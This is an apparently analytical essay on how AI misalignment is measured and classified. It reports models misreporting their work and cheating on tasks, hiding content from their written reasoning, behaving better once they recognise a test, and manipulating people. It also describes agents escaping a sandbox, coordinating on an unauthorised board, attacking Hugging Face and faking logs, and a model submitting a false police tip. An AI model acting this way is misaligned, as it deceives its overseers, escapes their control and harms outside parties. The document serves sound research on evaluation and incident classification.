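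AISI's December study tested another part of the ability to deceive by telling models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, which many developers read to check what a model is doing. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Newer models can also do more than earlier ones without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take the student about six. Neither result shows how often models hide their reasoning without being asked, and AISI gives no figure for this.

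Lies about finished work can be easy to overlook. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The automatic graders marked some runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers the model claimed to have used were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. A grader who relied on the model's account would have recorded a lower rate of cheating and no deception.

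### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at AISI, argues that research on scheming AI risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach sign language to chimpanzees and other apes. Several teams reported impressive conversations, but later analysis of video recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, showed that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

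The paper criticises the field's reliance on anecdotes. A single striking transcript can become famous even if the researchers tried many prompts to get it, and a reader can't tell how often the model would do the same again. The prompts can also lead the model. If a scenario tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then supplies evidence that its developers are about to replace it, the model may just be continuing the story it was given. The paper also objects to descriptions that assume human motives, and to studies without a proper control condition. A result such as "the model lied in 20% of runs" means little unless we know how often the model says false things when it has no reason to lie.

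Some later studies meet these objections quite well. Vaid's experiments on cheating included a comparison group that saw only honest work, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time. When researchers rewrote the instructions in the shutdown experiments, much of the apparent self-preservation disappeared. This supports Summerfield and colleagues, since the original result had depended heavily on wording.

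Apollo's definitions also suggest that testers should try to discourage deception as well as elicit it. If a model stops deceiving people as soon as the prompt tells it to be honest, Apollo would say that it has shown an instance of deceptively aligned behaviour but is not deceptively aligned. This standard is demanding, and it could miss important cases of deception, because a deployed model won't always be told to be honest.

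The critique has less force against the test in which Mythos 5 affected real people. No researcher had written a story that invited the model to go beyond the test, and it did so in nine of 43 runs, which is more than an anecdote. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then repeated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 and models from other companies behaved similarly. The objection about motives still applies, because establishing why the model did it takes further work.

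### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading someone and manipulating them can produce the same change of mind. An assistant that shows a customer accurate repair costs may sell as many warranties as one that plays on the customer's fear of being cheated. Only the second bypasses or exploits the customer's judgement, so measuring only the change of mind doesn't show whether an assistant persuaded or manipulated.

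Much of the research measures persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how far the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain moved when they discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more so.

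The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which sounds like legitimate argument. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People who change their minds because of false evidence have been misled, even though they used their own judgement. The study did not establish that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

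A smaller experiment measured manipulation more directly. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI assistants. The first was neutral, the second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a choice that was bad for them, and the third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

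| Assistant | Moved towards the harmful choice, financial decisions | Moved towards the harmful choice, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The neutral assistant is an important control because over a third of its users also moved towards the harmful financial choice. Giving the model a list of the tactics made no clear difference, perhaps because it had already learned them. The decisions were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

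All of these assistants did what the researchers told them to, so this too is a capability test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested both a model's capability and its propensity to manipulate people. In the study, 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with the model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model could manipulate people when told to, but how often it used the techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

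This is some of the best evidence for keeping the two categories apart. Frequent manipulation did not reliably mean effective manipulation, so a company needs to measure both. A model might manipulate people often but badly, like Assistant B in the earlier shop example, or rarely but well, like Assistant A. The results also varied by subject and country, so a company that tested only financial advice in Britain would learn little about health advice in India.

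Unlike these tests, Anthropic's simulated influence campaign measures how well a model can plan and operate a covert campaign, which may be a bigger practical threat than one persuasive conversation. But the simulation can't show whether the campaign would change anyone's mind, which would require testing it on people.

### When a model recognises the test

Situational awareness affects the other measurements because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Skill at lying won't necessarily distort a test of manipulation in this way. Apollo's definition of deceptive alignment describes the worst case, a model that acts aligned when it thinks oversight is strong and misaligned when it thinks oversight is weak. Such a model would look exactly like an aligned one on any test it recognised.

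Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $q$ of test cases. If it misbehaves at a rate $r_s$ when it suspects a test and $r_n$ when it doesn't, the tester will see a rate of

$$r_{\text{test}} = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_n$$

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model suspected a test that often, never misbehaved when it did, and misbehaved 10% of the time otherwise, it would misbehave in 0.4% of test cases.

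A larger test helps less than its size suggests. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent cases, a tester can usually be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the 960 suspicious cases are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, only 40 useful ones remain, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even this higher limit assumes that the 40 cases resemble ordinary use.

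This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model can consider that something might be a test without acting on it. The published figures for Anthropic's models count different things.

| Model | Figure | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% of cases | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% of audit transcripts | Evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made |
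| Mythos Preview, an earlier model | About 29% of transcripts | The model privately considered that it might be in a test |

AISI produced the top figure and Anthropic the other two. The 29% appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the 43% in a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For the 43%, an AI investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The equivalent figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

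cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That's a fair criticism. A model might notice a test and decide to explain its answer more fully, which would count towards the 43% but hardly matter for safety. Anthropic does acknowledge the wider problem. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

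In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so the fall may partly reflect awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

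AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, sometimes because the tools or data in the test are inconsistent. More realistic tests should help, at least until models learn to spot subtler signs.

### Experiments that vary the awareness

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is an unreliable way to measure how awareness of testing affects behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional manager in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. The model's belief may have changed its behaviour, but a model that has already decided on blackmail might also be less inclined to call the situation a test,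 and the comparison can't rule that out.

A better test changes only the model's awareness of being evaluated. Schoen and colleagues did this and found that models took covert actions less often when they were aware of evaluation and more often when they were unaware. They were therefore cautious about the large improvement from their own training, because the training had also made the models mention evaluation more often.

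peralice tried a simpler version on cheating. In one environment that tempts models to take a shortcut, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding the line hardly changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated, while Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often with it as without it. The table is also relevant to the disagreement about training and awareness. The newer model cheated 23 percentage points less than the older one without the line, which is consistent with better training, but the gap was 46 points when the line was included. A tester whose environment was recognisable as a test would therefore have measured twice the improvement.

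The result comes from only one environment, which peralice chose because the line had seemed the most telling change in earlier work, and the post describes the research as very tentative. "We are measuring your behaviour" also strongly hints at what the tester wants, so some of the fall could come from the model following an implied instruction. And Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test without the line, in which case 34% is too low an estimate of what it would do if it suspected nothing.

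Researchers can avoid the hint by changing the model instead of the prompt. Anthropic looks for internal activity that represents awareness of a test and suppresses that activity, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. The method depends on finding the right activity, and suppressing it could have other effects on the model, so the method works best alongside experiments that change the prompt.

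Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This belief seems to have served as an excuse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Similarly, Anthropic analysed Mythos 5's internal activity and found that the model was aware that its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

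If a model recognises a test, the test could underestimate or overestimate its misbehaviour. The model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks it is in a harmless exercise. AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could harm them.

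### What to record

These results support the EU Code's decision to list capabilities and propensities separately. Training reduced o3's covert actions without any sign that it had lost the ability to take them. Mythos 5.2 refused to leave the sandbox in most runs, but when it tried, it was better at escaping than earlier models. A single entry for "deception" or "evading oversight" would have combined each model's ability to do these things with its tendency to do them.

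Situational awareness is a capability, but a taxonomy that listed it only as one would miss its main effect, which is that it can change how a model behaves in tests. An investigator who records a propensity should also record whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether anyone had varied those signs to see what happened. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% or 34% of runs depending on one line in the prompt, so neither figure is much use without that line.

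A low rate of deception also needs a more cautious description than a high one. A model that deceives people in a fair test has shown that it sometimes will, but if a model doesn't deceive anyone and suspected a test nearly every time, the result is best recorded as "not observed under test". Developers would then have to rely more on monitoring models in real use. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use, but Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

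## How the definitions sort recorded incidents

People who record AI incidents can usually find out what a system did, but seldom how training shaped it or what information it had. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some evidence about this for two incidents from July 2026. A third case, in which people told an AI system to manipulate others, shows what changes when the bad intention comes from people.

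### What happened in the three cases

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data there, and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

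In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has since deactivated that model and delayed its most advanced training runs.

The second incident involved a much weaker model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case of Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The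 page contained no description of the killer, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip the model sent: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

The tip went to spam, and the police never passed it on for investigation. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

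The third case is the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave an AI assistant a hidden aim of steering people towards choices that were bad for them. The decisions were hypothetical, but the aim clearly came from the researchers' instruction.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Police tip | Instructed manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Repository 7.1: acts against human goals, values or ethical standards | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the people it advised |
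| Cause: a fault in training | Probably, but only inferred | Not shown | None needed, since the assistant followed instructions |
| Capability: a dangerous ability | Yes, hacking | Hardly, as the model only wrote a few sentences and sent a form | Yes, manipulation |
| Knowledge: knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | No, but misuse if it causes harm that the developer didn't intend |
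| Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it | No | No | No |
| Loss of control, as the EU Code defines it | Arguably, until 19 July | No | No |

### Whose goal the system violated

The Hugging Face attack went against nearly everyone's wishes. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended flaw in its target program. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so definitions based on the developer's wishes and those based on the user's give the same result here. Hugging Face was neither, and the MIT definition covers it only through its broader reference to human goals and ethical standards.

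Claude Haiku 4.5 had less explicit instructions. Anthropic had forbidden purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and any destructive submission, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Whether a false murder tip is "destructive" is debatable. The case resembles Hoang's chess test, where the model may have failed to infer an unstated rule. It is clearer under the ethical standard in the MIT definition, because inventing a witness statement about a real murder is wrong even if nobody has prohibited it.

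The definitions differ most on the manipulative assistant. It did what the researchers wanted but worked against the people it was advising. That makes it misaligned by the MIT Repository's wording, but not by a definition that considers only the developer's intent. In practice, someone coding a similar case would probably choose the MIT taxonomy's entry 4.3, on fraud and targeted manipulation, which puts the responsibility on the person.

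### Whether training was at fault

OpenAI names four kinds of misalignment that contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It tentatively attributes two of them to training.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found more and more attempts to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools. Training then reinforced this cheating, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened later. If so, the feedback was wrong, as in reward hacking.

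OpenAI's explanation for the unauthorised communication is closer to goal misgeneralisation. The company had trained agents to work together on shared tasks, where cooperation was the right behaviour, and believes that some then also cooperated on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment that removed the suspected cause to see whether the behaviour stopped. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence comes from the company that did the training.

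The attack is also an awkward example of reward hacking, because it didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the hidden code by cheating. They thought a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so submitting the code would have been successful reward hacking even without the far more serious attack. Meinke's term "reward-seeking" fits the attack better, because it describes what the agents were trying to do rather than what they gained.

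The test also encouraged cheating because, as in Baum's analysis, an agent that can't succeed within the rules has little to lose by breaking them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Anthropic's gap in the instructions explains the police tip more simply than any training fault does. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks might also have made the model too ready to submit a form, but that is a guess. A database that defined misalignment by its cause would have to leave this case undecided.

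### Which capabilities and surroundings mattered

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and used previously unknown software flaws, and they divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Capability tests on one agent at a time could miss what agents can do as a group.

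Writing a false tip, by contrast, requires no dangerous capability. The affordance that mattered was access to live websites. A taxonomy limited to dangerous capabilities would leave out the Philadelphia incident, and a capability threshold would not have prevented it.

Affordances also made a large difference at OpenAI. The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. The incident is therefore good evidence of what these models may do in a poorly guarded test, but we can infer little from it about how often customers would see such behaviour.

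SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the attack mainly as a familiar security problem, with exposed credentials and poor isolation of the systems that run code. This fairly describes how the agents got in, but it doesn't explain why they tried to. Coding the incident only as a security vulnerability would therefore leave out the cause of the agents' behaviour.

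### What the systems knew and intended

In the Hugging Face incident, there is strong evidence that agents knew the attack was unauthorised. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of those active on the board while the attack was growing joined it. The researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

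An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gives some idea of their motives. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents, with some agents having more than one motive. Gathering credentials in case they prove useful is power-seeking behaviour, even though the agents mostly wanted to pass a test.

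The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain some faked output. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seldom mentioned hiding anything from people. That distinction could matter under California's SB 53, which covers deceiving a developer to subvert monitoring. It also separates this case from deceptive alignment as Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe it, in which a system pursues a long-term goal and deliberately takes power away from people.

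The transcripts behind these findings were far too long for the researchers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The findings may therefore make the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

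The police tip was false, since the model had seen nobody, but it isn't clear whether the falsehood was intentional. The model may have been producing sample text for an "example task" without considering that detectives might read it. The tip also doesn't meet the definition of deception in the survey *AI Deception*, which requires someone to form a false belief and act on it, because nobody did.

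One way to investigate what a system knew is to change what it is told. Anthropic did this after other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. This false information may not fully explain their behaviour, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions. Rerunning the Philadelphia task with a note that real detectives read the form would be a similar test.

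### Whether anyone lost control

OpenAI regained control of its agents without extreme cost, so the attack doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. The EU Code's wording is harder to apply. The agents did not follow the limits OpenAI had set for 11 days, from the start of the new message board on 8 July until OpenAI's security alert on 19 July, but for most of that time nobody was trying to stop them.

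The early warnings did not reach the right people. In late May, an internal team saw unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected software and wiped the board without realising its importance. The agents soon made another. Once OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it was able to shut down the main model. Control seems to have lapsed because people didn't know they needed to use it. The incident probably best fits Stix and colleagues' category of "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but which people can end. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes loss-of-control incidents as a possibility.

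Anthropic could have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 at any time, but for 72 days it didn't know there was anything to stop. None of the main definitions of lost control covers this case. An incident record could capture it by giving both the date of the event and the date someone noticed it.

### The counts in the AI Incident Database

Neither company's report makes clear how common such behaviour is. The July 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database has 261 incidents in the MIT domain for system safety and failures, and 253 of them are in entry 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The other eight fall under misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, or AI welfare, so misaligned AI accounts for at most 0.8% of the 988 classified incidents, and possibly none.

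Software assigned these categories, and even a small error rate in a large category can produce more misplaced incidents than a small category contains. If 5% of the 253 incidents belonged under misaligned AI instead, that category would gain about 13 cases, more than the eight in all the other entries. Such mistakes seem likely because "lack of capability or robustness" describes almost any failure, and news reports rarely include the goal a system was pursuing.

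The database also contains few pre-deployment incidents, with only 22 coded as happening before deployment and 958 after. The MIT taxonomy defines deployment as use by end users rather than just by developers, so both July incidents, which happened in developers' own tests, would count as pre-deployment. Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip in October, too late for the snapshot. Even if the Hugging Face attack were added, its 700 attacking agents would probably count as one incident.

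Someone who searches this dataset for misaligned AI will find almost nothing, but the small number is weak evidence of how often AI systems act against people's goals.

Cases of people directing AI to deceive are much easier to find. The database has 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Together these make up 28% of the total, including some cases without deception, such as surveillance. A journalist can usually recognise a scam without knowing how the model works.

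### A corpus of user complaints

*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them "overeagerness", 43.1% "other misalignment" and 6.0% "reward hacking". A report can have several labels, so the percentages can't be added together.

| | AI Incident Database, July 2026 | User reports |
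|---|---|---|
| Main sources | News reports | GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong |
| Number classified | 988 | 3,607 |
| What gets a record in | An incident involving AI, including misuse by people | A complaint that an agent misbehaved |
| Nearest label for incompetence | Lack of capability or robustness, 253 incidents | None among the labels shown |
| Nearest labels for misalignment | At most eight incidents | Overeagerness, other misalignment, reward hacking and several more |

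Much of the difference comes from the sources. Programmers use GitHub to share code and report faults, so the corpus contains many complaints from people who had asked an agent for something specific and could see that it had done something else. Such complaints rarely make the news. The classifier rated 78.8% of the reports as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4% as severe.

The labels also affect how common misalignment appears to be. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix one bug, and the agent also rewrites three other files and breaks them. In the user corpus, this could count as both "overeagerness" and a "destructive action". If a newspaper covered it, the AI Incident Database's classifier might well label it a lack of capability or robustness. The same behaviour would then support a claim that misalignment is everywhere in the user corpus and a claim that it hardly exists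 in the database.

Even within the corpus, the figure for reward hacking depends on which behaviours the label covers. "Metric spoofing" (2.4%) and "test tampering" (1.2%) have separate labels, though many researchers would call both reward hacking. Combining the three would give between 6.0% and 9.7%, depending on how much they overlap. Users also can't see how a model was trained, so these labels identify behaviour that looks like reward hacking, whether or not training rewarded it.

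The percentages describe complaints rather than the behaviour of AI agents in general, because nobody files a report when an agent does what it should. The published figures also exclude posts from X and any report that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence, which could remove many of the ambiguous cases. Over two-fifths of reports have the label "other misalignment", which is so vague that readers can learn little from it except that someone was unhappy with what the agent did.

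### Whether two coders would agree

Having people check the labels would help, but people disagree too. The two experts in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's test scored only 0.31 for agreement on the severity of harms. That score doesn't show how well they would agree on whether a system was misaligned, which seems harder to judge from a news report than the harm the system caused.

A test of agreement on the database's categories would also need careful reading. Suppose two coders each put 97% of the safety failures under lack of capability, choosing them at random. They would still agree about 94% of the time:

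$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. If they actually agreed on 97% of incidents, it would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.97 - 0.94}{1 - 0.94} = 0.5$$

Agreement of 97% between the coders would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Nearly all of it would come from the easy cases, and the coders might still disagree about most of the incidents that at least one of them considered misaligned.

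Anthropic's hacking-test incidents show how such a disagreement can arise. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic acknowledges the misconfiguration but also calls Claude's actions misaligned. These accounts are compatible, because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, while the misalignment concerns what they did there. A coder who had to choose a single label could therefore defend either malfunction or misalignment.
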